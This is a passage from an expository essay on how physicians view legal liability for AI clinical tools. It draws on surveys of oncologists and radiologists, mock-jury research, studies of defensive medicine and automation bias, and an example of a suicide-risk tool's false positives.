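Physicians disagree about who should be responsible for AI, and their answers depend on which responsibility they are asked about. In a 2024 survey of 204 American oncologists by Andrew Hantel and colleagues, 90.7% said AI developers should be responsible for legal problems arising from its use, 47.1% said physicians should be, and 43.1% said hospitals should be. Respondents could choose more than one. About three quarters thought oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% were confident that they could judge whether a model's data represented their patients. Many therefore accepted a duty they doubted they could carry out, and the federal rule on discrimination presents the same difficulty.

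European radiologists expected to bear more of the responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a bad outcome from an AI system, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because what people expect of the law can differ from what they think is fair. The review *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* reports that about 38% of respondents across four surveys raised concerns about accountability, but the figure ranged from 12% to 85%, so the average means little.

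### Whether liability changes care

The mock-jury studies show that AI advice can change verdicts. They did not involve physicians treating patients, so they cannot show that fear of a verdict changes clinical decisions. Bernstein worries that this fear will lead to more defensive medicine, in which physicians order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A radiologist who sees no cancer, for example, might order another scan because the AI's warning will stay in the record. This is plausible, and psychiatrists have described similar fears in interviews. One asked of AI advice, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" However, the interviews do not establish whether these fears change what physicians do.

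The evidence about liability in general is better. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared active-duty members of the American armed forces, who could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, with their relatives, who could. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less intensive hospital care, with no clear sign of worse outcomes. Liability therefore seems to affect what physicians do, at least modestly. The study did not involve AI advice, and a specific warning that a lawyer could later show to a jury might have a larger effect than a general fear of being sued.

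Accountability can also make people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the others. The students were not physicians, and explaining oneself to a researcher is much milder than facing a lawsuit, but the result is a reason to be cautious about removing physicians' liability altogether.

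Physicians may also resist advice for reasons that have little to do with legal liability. Ekaterina Jussupow and colleagues surveyed medical students and physicians and found more resistance to AI among those who saw it as a threat to their professional identity. A law that protected such physicians from lawsuits might not make them more willing to accept a tool's advice, because they would still feel the decision should be theirs.

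If legal fear does push physicians towards following warnings, the harm will depend on what the warning leads to. In radiology it may be an unnecessary scan, with some cost and anxiety. In the earlier suicide risk example, 498 of the 538 patients flagged by the tool were not going to attempt suicide. A psychiatrist who admitted all 538 to protect herself in court would deprive hundreds of people of their liberty, and few could prove that they would have been safe at home.
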